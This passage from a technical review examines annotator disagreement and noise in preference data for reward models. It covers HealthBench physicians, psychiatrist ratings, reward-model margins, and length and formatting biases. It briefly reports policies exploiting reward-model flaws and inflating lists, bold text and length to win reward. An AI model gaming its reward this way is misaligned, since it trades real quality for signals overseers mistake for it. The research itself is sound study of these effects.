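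### Doctors and missing information

The clearest evidence that disagreement varies by prompt comes from medicine. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations for testing language models, in which doctors judged whether a response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which combined a prompt, a response and a criterion. Since 77% of all judgements were positive, two judgements picked at random would differ about 35% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

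Annotators disagreed least often (19%) on whether responses expressed the right amount of uncertainty and most often (30%) on whether they asked for missing context. A separate process had established by consensus whether some of the prompts involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
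| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed twice as often when information was missing, but no more often when the medicine itself was uncertain. This may be because doctors who don't know the answer can still agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. When the patient's age or symptoms are missing, they may each imagine a different patient.

We can roughly convert these rates into noise scales. If every case within a type split doctors in the same proportion, 93% would take the majority view on a prompt with no uncertainty and 83% on one with missing information. The corresponding margins are 2.6 and 1.6. If the underlying differences were the same size, the noise scale would be about 1.6 times larger when information is missing. That is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the 16-fold difference between the typo and the hidden error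 in the worked example. The estimate is rough because the doctors judged responses against criteria instead of comparing two responses, and some prompts may be much noisier than the average for their type.

The type of prompt explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as a modest effect. But most cases had just two graders, who either agreed or didn't, and much of the variation is chance. Even a factor that doubles the rate of disagreement can explain only a few per cent of the variation.

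Their attempt to predict disagreement from the text is more discouraging. They represented the meaning of each prompt, response and criterion as a list of numbers and trained a simple model on these lists. The model scored 0.485 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, while one using features such as word count scored 0.58. Methods that estimate a prompt's noise from its text could face the same difficulty, although the consensus labels show that doctors can recognise at least some of the prompts that will divide them.

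### Psychiatrists and counsellors

Mental health care has more questions without a single correct answer. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, wrote 57 deliberately ambiguous questions about how urgently a patient needs care and how to document a visit. Eight clinicians rated the validity of each question's five possible answers from 0 to 100, which produced 657 sets of ratings.

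Lamparth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows any number of raters. It ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8, depending on the question. Unlike the HelpSteer team, they kept the questions with low agreement, because removing them could have removed the ambiguity they wanted to study. Since they chose ambiguous questions on purpose, their results show how much agreement can vary within one profession but not how common ambiguous questions are.

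They also converted the ratings into preferences with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each clinician their own noise level. It has no separate noise level for each question, so when a question confuses everyone, the model estimates smaller differences between its answers.

Experts can disagree even after they train together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising, then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities, such as empathy and the risk of harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. It was between 0.09 and 0.30 for all eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for fair agreement.

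The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their ratings of these differed from the average by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, only about 30% more than the 0.46 points for responses about ADHD.

Interviews showed that much of the disagreement came from different standards. One psychiatrist first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The third gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional. That psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that the first psychiatrist had given a 4.

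This last disagreement would matter less in preference data. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every response a 2 rarely favours one response over another, and someone who is always a point stricter than a colleague can still make the same choices. Low agreement on ratings can therefore exaggerate how much people would disagree in comparisons. But the first two psychiatrists would still disagree about a safe but cold reply, because they weight safety and warmth differently.

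Agreement can also be high in the same field when the question is narrower. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support responses. Their kappa was 0.80 on how far a response soothed the user and 0.69 on how far it helped them see the situation differently, but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few responses (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Still, the results suggest that knowing a prompt's subject isn't enough to predict how noisy the judgements will be.

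### Contested requests

Disagreement about what a chatbot should refuse to do is common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2. Differences between two refusals contributed to the disagreement in 20% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and none of HelpSteer2's. This is probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, in which people tried to get harmful answers. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The amount of contested material therefore depends heavily on where developers get their prompts.

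Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildBench, a test made from real requests to chatbots. They trained a reward model to predict which responses would divide people, used it to rank the prompts, and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied while others refused, and in another 8 the request was underspecified. The ranking came from the model's predictions, not new human votes, but it suggests that refusals are a major source of strong disagreement.

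Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors also predicted much of the disagreement. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 provide little evidence about differences between countries, because all their annotators were fluent in English and all of HelpSteer2's lived in the United States. A larger and more international group might disagree more about the same prompts.

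### Estimates of wrong labels

Some researchers try to estimate how many preference labels are wrong without asking more people. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
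| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The highest figure is hard to believe as an error rate, because binary labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be hardly better than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues' method treats each response separately, while the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP come from comparisons, so a good response that lost to a better one could look mislabelled. The classifier may also be bad at predicting these labels.

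A low rate of flagged labels doesn't show that annotators would agree. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. Yet when Wang and colleagues started collecting HelpSteer2 with guidelines based largely on HelpSteer's, annotators agreed with a kappa of just 0.465. Cleanlab also can't distinguish mistakes from sincere minority opinions, and Zhang and colleagues counted more of the latter.

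### Noise, small differences and opposed values

Agreement can be low without noisy judgement when the responses differ little. In HelpSteer2, kappa for coherence was only 0.428 even after cleaning, but the average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4, so there was little real difference for annotators to agree on.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated counselling in Japanese, with 8 to 10 experts rating each transcript. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales but only 0.03 on the fifth, which covered how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change. The experts noted that the simulated clients hardly resisted, which left them little to judge.

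In HealthBench, doctors nearly always agreed about clearly good responses and split more often over borderline ones. Part of this pattern arises automatically, because Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality from the same judgements they used to measure disagreement. When they estimated quality for each case only from the other cases, the pattern was weaker but still there.

Asking the same person twice would help separate noise from opposed values. Suppose 60% of people choose response A. If everyone has a fixed opinion, two people agree 52% of the time, but the same person gives the same answer both times. If instead everyone is equally unsure and chooses A with a probability of 60%, a person's two answers also match only 52% of the time.

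No doctor in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure how consistent each doctor was. They cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical, a borderline diagnosis, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas think similar inconsistency could explain a large part of the disagreement in HealthBench.

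More annotators per pair would also help. HealthBench has two graders in 94% of cases, and two graders will agree half the time even on a case that divides doctors evenly. But neither more annotators nor repeated judgements would make it possible to tell a small difference in quality from a large one that is hard to see.

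## Measurements on trained reward models

If disagreement shrinks reward margins, a trained reward model should have smaller margins on pairs where annotators disagree than on pairs where they agree. Zhang and colleagues checked this with the individual votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found little difference.

### Agreed, tied and disputed pairs

Several reward models were trained on each dataset, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. Some learned from one majority label per pair and others from every annotator's label. Most used the Bradley–Terry loss, but the HelpSteer2 models also included regression models, which predict annotators' scores directly and minimise the squared error. Two large public reward models, from Skywork and NVIDIA (Nemotron), were tested only on MultiPref because both had trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

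The researchers then sorted the test pairs by how annotators had voted. On an agreed pair, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On a tied pair, most annotators reported a tie. On a strongly disputed pair, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

| Reward model | Training labels | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | How often a strongly disputed pair has the smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
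| Skywork 27B, on MultiPref | Its own | 84% | 76% | 49% |
| Nemotron 70B, on MultiPref | Its own | 7.33 | 3.48 | 40% |
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | Majority | 79% | 66% | 46% |
| Bradley–Terry, MultiPref | Individual | 67% | 58% | 44% |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 75% | 67% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, HelpSteer2 | Individual | 72% | 63% | 49% |
| Regression, HelpSteer2 | Majority | 1.57 | 0.86 | 49% |
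| Regression, HelpSteer2 | Individual | 0.68 | 0.34 | 48% |

The middle columns give average margins. For Skywork and the Bradley–Terry models, the margin is shown as the predicted probability, in percent, that the higher-reward response is preferred. For Nemotron and the regression models, it is the difference in reward, so their numbers aren't comparable with the percentages.

The last column gives the AUROC, which here is how often a randomly chosen strongly disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. It would be 100% if disagreement always shrank the margin and 50% if margins had nothing to do with disagreement. All eight results are slightly below 50%. Each test set has fewer than 80 strongly disputed pairs, which gives each figure a standard error of about four percentage points, so most of them are indistinguishable from chance.

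Nemotron's 40% probably reflects a real difference, opposite to the one the theory predicts. A likely reason is that reward models' scores tend to depend on length and format, which people often disagree about. Two responses that differ in length or format would then cause disagreement and also get a wide margin.

The regression model that learned from majority labels comes closest to the prediction. Its average margin was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on all pairs with diverging preferences and 1.34 on the strongly disputed ones. That is a reduction of 15–22%, which is small for pairs on which people chose opposite responses. (The 49% in the table seems low given these averages. The comparison group may include tied pairs, whose small margins would pull it down.)

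All the models gave smaller margins to tied pairs than to pairs on which annotators agreed. They can apparently detect when two responses are about equally good, but not when people will disagree about which is better. *Beyond the Binary* similarly distinguishes prompts that allow several correct answers from pairs of responses that paraphrase each other. People may disagree in both cases, but the responses look alike only in the second.

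### What the percentages leave out

The percentages refer to the response that the reward model scores higher, so they can't average below 50%. If a model's margins on some group of pairs were scattered randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average would still be 67%. An average of 66% on tied pairs therefore doesn't show that the model consistently prefers one kind of response. A wide margin also counts the same whether it favors the response most people preferred or the one they rejected.

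Skywork's margins are much too large for MultiPref's annotators. Its higher-reward response matched 65% of individual annotators' choices, but its average predicted probability was 76% even on tied pairs. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels was also overconfident, matching 66% of choices but predicting 79% on average for agreed pairs. When trained on individual labels, the model matched 65% of choices and predicted 67% on average for agreed pairs and 58% for tied ones. Its margins were about the right size on average, but they still didn't identify which pairs were disputed.

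Sorting pairs by only a few votes also shrinks the expected gap between the groups. Suppose 95% of people prefer the better response on half the pairs and 75% do on the other half. The correct margins are 2.9 and 1.1. With four annotators per pair, some of the noisier pairs will get four matching votes by chance, and some of the clearer ones will get a dissenting vote. A perfect reward model would then have an average margin of 2.4 on the unanimous pairs and 1.5 on the rest. The gap falls from 1.8 to 0.9, which would still be easy to see, so this sorting error can't explain why the trained models show almost no gap.

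Language models used as judges have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave one the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, which allows ties, and counted how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref it picked one for 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, 74% of pairs with diverging preferences and 76% of strongly disputed pairs, compared with 43% of pairs that annotators called ties. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 65%, 57%, 65% and 52%, in the same order. Developers who collect one label per pair from such a judge would lose most of the disagreement before training a reward model.

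### Majority labels and individual votes

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, starting from the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The soft labels produced smaller margins, which seems to support the theory. The two studies are compatible because Fang and colleagues compared two kinds of label on the same data, while Zhang and colleagues mainly compared agreed pairs with disputed ones.

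A majority label discards the dissenting vote in a 3–1 split, while individual votes and soft labels keep it. Entered separately, three votes for A and one for B give four times the loss of a soft label of 0.75 for A, so the same margin minimizes both. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows likewise for image classifiers that drawing one vote per image in each round of training has the same expected objective as using the soft label. In that study, however, training on single votes worked better than training on soft labels when there were only a few votes per image.

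In Zhang and colleagues' results, keeping the dissenting votes also shrank margins. On MultiPref, switching from majority to individual labels lowered the average prediction on agreed pairs from 79% to 67%, equivalent to a drop in margin from about 1.3 to 0.7. On HelpSteer2, where fewer pairs had diverging preferences, the margin fell only from about 1.1 to 0.9. Margins shrank more on the dataset with more disagreement, as the theory predicts, though two datasets are weak evidence for a trend. The researchers also kept the best-performing version of each model from training. Margins tend to grow as training continues, so some of the difference could come from how long each selected version had trained.

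Surprisingly, the margins shrank even on pairs where annotators agreed. They also fell by about half on MultiPref's tied pairs. The noise seems to have lowered every margin by a similar proportion, rather than lowering those on disputed pairs most.

This could happen if the reward model, which has to predict the noise on a new pair from similar ones, can't tell from the text which pairs people will dispute. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have 4–0 votes and the other half have 3–1 votes. There are three possible outcomes:

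- With individual votes and no clue in the text, all the pairs look like one group with 87.5% agreement. They all get a margin of 1.9.
- With individual votes and a clear clue, the 3–1 pairs get a margin of 1.1, while the margins on the 4–0 pairs keep growing until training stops.
- With majority labels, every pair looks unanimous, and all the margins keep growing.

The MultiPref results resemble the first outcome for individual votes and the last one for majority labels. But the text does contain some information about disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the spread of opinions as well as the average, the models identified strongly disputed pairs 58–65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The ordinary reward models didn't use this information in their margins. A larger model, or one trained on more data, might use it better, in which case its margins would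 shrink more on noisy prompts than on others.

The experiments so far support the claims that majority labels inflate margins and that keeping the dissenting votes reduces them. They don't show the main distortion the theory predicts, in which noisy prompts get smaller margins than clear ones. Fang and colleagues didn't report margins separately for agreed and disputed pairs, and in Zhang and colleagues' data the difference is close to zero. If all margins shrink by the same factor, developers can correct for it by adjusting β.

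*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes a similar pattern outside preference data. 

This 2026 study trained classifiers to label online posts as hateful, offensive or neither. On posts near the boundary between hateful and offensive, accuracy was almost the same with soft labels (60.5%) as with majority labels (59.5%). But soft labels lowered the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers on these posts from 71% to 65%.

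### Which margins look better depends on the test

Researchers often check the size of margins by comparing predicted probabilities with recorded choices. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probability. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

Fang and colleagues tested their models on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, and on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear right answer. Training on MultiPref with soft labels gave a better Brier score than training with majority labels on PPE-P (0.236 against 0.295) but a worse one on RewardBench (0.209 against 0.194). Accuracy with soft labels was also higher on PPE-P (59.3% against 57.1%) and lower on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%).

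The two models trained on PersonalLLM, another of the training sets, give a cleaner comparison because they were almost equally accurate on PPE-P (59.2% and 59.5%). The average loss was 0.73 with soft labels and 1.25 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69, so both models' margins were too large for this benchmark, but the majority-label model's were much further off.

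Calibration results also depend on which answer counts as correct. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that the usual calibration test penalises a model for matching a split among people. If 62% of people choose one answer and the model gives it a probability of 62%, a test that counts only the majority answer as correct will rate the model as underconfident.

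Scoring reward models against majority labels can favor exaggerated reward margins. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A, and one reward model predicts 73% while another predicts 95%. The second model has a better (lower) Brier score against the majority label, 0.003 versus 0.073, but a worse one against individual votes, 0.246 versus 0.197.

Fang and colleagues also used their MultiPref reward models to train a policy. The soft-label and majority-label models did about equally well at best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of rewards. In PPO, where the size of rewards also matters, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon got worse. This may be partly because larger margins weaken the effective KL penalty if β stays the same. But the policy also got worse when trained with a model that learned from soft labels and predicted a variance for each response, so majority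 labels can't be the only cause.

### Scores for many responses to one prompt

Votes on single pairs give little information about how widely a reward model spreads its scores on any one prompt. To measure this spread directly, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, picked ten prompts at random, and used the model to score 100 responses to each. They plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal where score and rank match, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt.

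The researchers call this miscalibration, by which they mean that scores don't match ranks, not that predicted votes don't match real ones. Points can fall off the line for several reasons, as these made-up rewards for three responses show.

| Prompt | Rewards | Margin between best and worst | Predicted share preferring the best to the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 88% |
| B | 10, 11, 12 | 2 | 88% |
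| C | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| D | 0, 0.1, 2 | 2 | 88% |

The ranks are the same on all four prompts, but the rewards differ. Every reward on B is 10 points higher than on A, and this higher offset has no effect on margins or votes. C has a smaller spread than A, which does affect them. D has the same overall spread as A but a different shape, because two of its responses are nearly tied.

The rewards for C are calibrated to people's votes if 62% of people prefer the best response to the worst. Even then, the small spread could come from noisy judgement or from responses that are nearly the same. A hundred answers to the question about the South African president will mostly name the same person, while a hundred short stories may vary widely in quality. The plot therefore shows that the distribution of scores differs between prompts, but not that annotator noise is the cause.

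### Differences between kinds of task

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found that reward scores differed between subject areas. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they wanted to choose useful training prompts from five million new ones in areas such as mathematics, programming and creative writing. They used a generative reward model, a language model that compares a response with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. About 90% of the prompts scored above 0.5, and many of the highest scores went to responses that exploited flaws in the reward model, so the researchers kept the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores.

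Shen and colleagues normalised the scores within each area before choosing prompts, because scores were distributed differently across areas. Otherwise, areas with generally low scores would have supplied too many of the prompts. Annotator noise is only one possible cause of these differences. Another is that the reference varied. For reasoning tasks it was a known correct answer, but for most other tasks it was the best of several responses from a language model, so a score of 0.8 didn't mean the same thing in both. Shen and colleagues didn't test the normalisation separately from the rest of their method.

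Another analysis measured how much five sampled responses to each prompt differed, by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. When the reward model had no correct answer to refer to, as in creative writing and role play, its scores differed more as the texts differed more. When it had one, or when a program checked the response, scores could differ a lot even between very similar texts.

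This suggests that, besides annotator noise and real similarity, margins may be small because the reward model fails to detect an important difference. For example, one wrong digit can ruin a calculation without changing much of the text. More careful annotators wouldn't help if the reward model couldn't detect the error.

### Margins and accuracy by category

Papers directly report margins by category less often than they report accuracy. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for studying the internals of reward models, gives average margins for four kinds of preference, including helpfulness and verbosity. It used 200 pairs for each kind except verbosity, which had 95. The averages ranged from about 4 to 10 in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, a reward model of similar size.

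The hundredfold gap between the two models mostly reflects their different units, so it's meaningless to compare their raw margins. Within each model, though, the average margin varied across kinds of preference, by a factor of 2.5 in one model and 5 in the other. If the Skywork numbers are Bradley–Terry margins, they imply that at least 98% of people would agree on a typical pair, and few sets of human votes are that one-sided. The averages don't include any measure of how much people disagreed about these pairs, so they can't show whether noise explains the variation.

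Accuracy varies a lot between categories too. *RightDiff* (2026) reports results on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to detect reward models that score style instead of content. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the correct response 85.5% of the time on safety, 71.4% on mathematics, 61.7% on chat and 49.7% on code, which is no better than chance.

These figures have no simple relationship to human disagreement. Safety has the highest accuracy, although people often disagree about refusals in MultiPref. A benchmark fixes one response as correct in advance, so a model can score well by applying the same refusal policy as the benchmark, even if people disagree about that policy. The poor result on code could come from annotators who couldn't judge programs, but code may also be hard for a reward model of this size.

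Accuracy also doesn't measure how much a mistake affects training. Suppose the reward model scores a wrong program above a correct one. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.5 multiplies the wrong program's odds over the correct one by 1.22 if its score is 0.1 higher, and by almost 3,000 if its score is 4 higher.

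## Experiments on which behaviours gain or lose weight

Unequal noise should favour behaviours that annotators can judge at a glance, such as a friendly tone, over ones that are hard to check, such as correctness. Tone outweighed correctness for this reason in the earlier example with two features. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan similarly write in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* that real learned rewards often put more weight on length and agreeing with the user, and less on getting the facts right.

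The same pattern could arise without any difference in noise. If annotators like long answers even when the extra length adds nothing, the reward model will learn to score long answers highly. This shared bias shifts the average judgement, unlike noise, which scatters judgements around it.

### How to tell noise from shared bias

A bias towards length adds a term to the reward margin:

learned margin = ( true margin + b · difference in length ) / q(x),

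where b is the strength of the bias. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is a unit longer. If b and q(x) are both 1, 73% of annotators choose the longer answer and the reward model learns a margin of 1. If b is 0, the votes split evenly however noisy they are, because zero divided by any noise scale is still zero. So noise can't create a preference for something annotators don't care about. It can only change how much one thing they care about counts relative to another.

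A strong bias can also lead most annotators to choose the worse answer. If the better answer leads by 1 in quality but is two units shorter, the learned margin is −1 and 73% of annotators choose the worse answer. Noise can move the vote closer to 50–50 but can't give the worse answer a majority.

The two explanations also make different predictions about hard questions. Noise shrinks every weight on a hard question by the same factor, so length should count for less. But annotators who can't check an answer may take its length as a sign of quality, so length should count for more. Researchers could test this by estimating the weights on length and correctness separately for easy and hard questions, as economists do when they compare groups of consumers.

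### Correcting for annotators who can't judge

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan ran the experiment closest to the theory. They chose a setting in which annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, and changed the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well each judgement could be expected to match the annotator's true preferences. They call this reliability-aware preference learning. The resulting models gave factuality a higher value than existing methods did.

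The simplest correction of this kind puts a known noise scale, q(x), into the formula. With q(x) = 4, a 62% vote for the correct answer gives a margin of 2 instead of 0.5.

Factuality would gain weight whether or not noise had caused the shortfall. Suppose the factual error was minor, most annotators noticed it, and only 62% thought it mattered enough to decide their vote. The true margin is then 0.5, but a model that assumes q(x) = 4 still raises it to 2, four times too large. So the result shows that a reliability term can increase the value of factuality, as the theory implies, but it doesn't show how much of the usual shortfall comes from noise.

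Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan also include more than noise in unreliable feedback, which they attribute to knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. Someone who lacks knowledge or time may well guess, but a cognitive bias can push everyone in the same direction. Scaling up the margin would then make the mistake larger.

Reliability is also hard to measure without assuming the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on consistency, for example whether they make the same choice when asked again or when the question is framed differently. But an annotator who always picks the longer response would make the same choice every time and get an excellent score.

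The same paper suggests multiplying each annotator's part of the loss by their reliability score, which works differently from a noise scale. If half the votes on a group of questions come from experts who choose the correct answer 88% of the time, and half from novices who choose it 62% of the time, the reward model learns a margin of 1.1. Ignoring the novices raises the margin to 2. But if novices cast all the votes, giving them less weight leaves the best-fitting margin at 0.5.

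Relying more on pairs where people agree could make a reward model with shared weights learn even less about correctness. Huang, Zong and colleagues take this approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, and object to the usual practice of treating heavily disputed pairs like unanimous ones. Their approach makes sense if disputed votes are mostly mistakes, but it would do this harm if the disputed pairs are also the main source of evidence about correctness.

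A better way to test the theory would be to change only the annotators' reliability. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, came close to this by collecting deliberately unreliable comparisons from small language models and from people with limited time. They wanted to know whether training still works with such feedback, and which kind of training to use. To find out which behaviours lose weight, researchers could similarly give one group of annotators a minute per pair and another group 20 minutes, train a reward model on each group's votes, and compare the weights on correctness and length.

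### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF often makes a model's responses longer, and that the reward models it studied learned little from most of their training data. Most training pairs had reward margins close to zero, and the large margins tended to correlate with length.

Unequal noise would produce this result if annotators cared a little about length, which is easy to see, and a lot about qualities they found hard to judge. A plain bias towards long answers would produce it too. Or the votes may have contained plenty of information about quality that the reward models were too weak to extract, since length is also easy for a neural network to learn.

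People tend to choose longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) looked at about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Some of this preference is presumably justified, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

How much length matters also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where people usually want detail, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct answer. Their reward model has separate outputs for quality and length, and a third output that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

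r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + p(x) · length reward(x, y).

They trained it on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between long answers to questions, and compared it with a standard reward model and two designed to remove the influence of length. One balances the training data, and the other, Odin, separates length from quality inside the model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation between reward and length | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs |
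|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Removing the influence of length everywhere lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points, so length helped predict what annotators wanted. The adaptive model regained the lost accuracy and did slightly better than the standard one.

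The last two columns are less informative than they look, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without independently judging what each question needed. A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers will almost inevitably do well on pairs where the longer answer was preferred and badly on pairs where it wasn't.

A separate test on forum posts about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice gives more convincing evidence. The correlation between people's ratings and length varied by topic, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed this variation more closely than the other models' did. Policy training gave a similar result. The standard reward model made the policy's answers 32% longer than the starting model's, while the adaptive one made them 15% longer. GPT-4o judged the adaptive version's answers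 better in 37% of comparisons and the standard version's better in 28%, with the rest tied.

None of this requires unequal noise. People may just want more detail about some things than others. A noise scale q(x) would divide the whole reward by the same number, including the part for quality, whereas p(x) changes only the part for length. A reward model could include both:

r(x, y) = ( quality(x, y) + p(x) · length reward(x, y) ) / q(x).

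If the weights on length and quality were both equally shrunken for legal questions, noise would be the better explanation. If only the weight on length were small, the reason would probably be that people wanted shorter legal answers. Bu and colleagues didn't run this comparison, and identifying q(x) would also require assuming that quality has the same true weight on every topic.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

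Formatting is easier to study because researchers can remove it without changing what an answer says. For each of several patterns, such as bold text and lists, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues collected 200 answers that used the pattern and made a copy of each without it. A judge that ignores formatting should prefer each version half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the pattern won, counting each tie as half a win.

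| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |

An emoji is at least as easy to notice as a list, yet FsfairX usually scored the emoji version lower, so visibility alone doesn't determine which patterns gain weight. FsfairX's preferences mostly matched its training data, in which preferred answers contained more bold text, lists and links than rejected ones but slightly fewer emojis. It therefore seems more likely that FsfairX learned its annotators' average preferences than that noise distorted its rewards.

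In the AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 was the judge, 43% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 17% of rejected ones. In the human votes from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 8% and 5%. The two datasets have different prompts and answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Disagreement between annotators can't explain GPT-4's preference for bold text, because GPT-4 was the only judge, though its judgements could still be noisier on some prompts than on others.

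The researchers then deliberately created a bias. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons judged by GPT-4, deleted every pair that contained the pattern they were studying, and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that pattern and the label always favoured the answer that had it.

When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the reward model scored the list version higher 77.5% of the time, up from 51% for the baseline. The same share of bold pairs raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Even with list pairs at only 0.14% of the data, the rate for lists rose to 71.5%.

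So few pairs could have such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. Both answers had the same content, so formatting was the only difference to learn from, and every label agreed. This result resembles the earlier worked example, where consistent votes on a trivial typo produced a large margin, and it supports part of the theory.

But the researchers varied the number of biased pairs and kept the labels in those pairs perfectly consistent. The experiment therefore shows that a shared bias is enough to distort a reward model, without any change in noise. To test the effect of noise, they could have kept the number of list pairs fixed and labelled the list version as better in 60%, 80% or 100% of them. They would also have needed to measure the size of the margins, since a win rate shows only which version has the higher reward.

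Llama-3-8B-it already used a lot of lists and bold text, and it used more of both after DPO with any of four reward models. This happened even with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained no examples of these patterns. In further experiments that started from a model with less of this formatting bias, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which both learn from the policy's new answers during training, increased the bias more than a single round of DPO did.

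Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that this happens because adding a list is much easier than improving an answer. If so, a behaviour can spread through a policy even when its reward is modest. A policy that writes lists everywhere doesn't prove that the reward model gives lists a large weight, let alone that noise is the cause.

Researchers can also reduce these biases without knowing anything about noise. The same team added a separate output for formatting and penalised any link between the main reward and formatting. This cut the win rate for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little effect on accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports reducing several biases by changing a reward model's internal workings, without harming its quality. Both methods would work whatever caused the bias, so their success is weak evidence for any particular cause.

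### From long answers to overconfident ones

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

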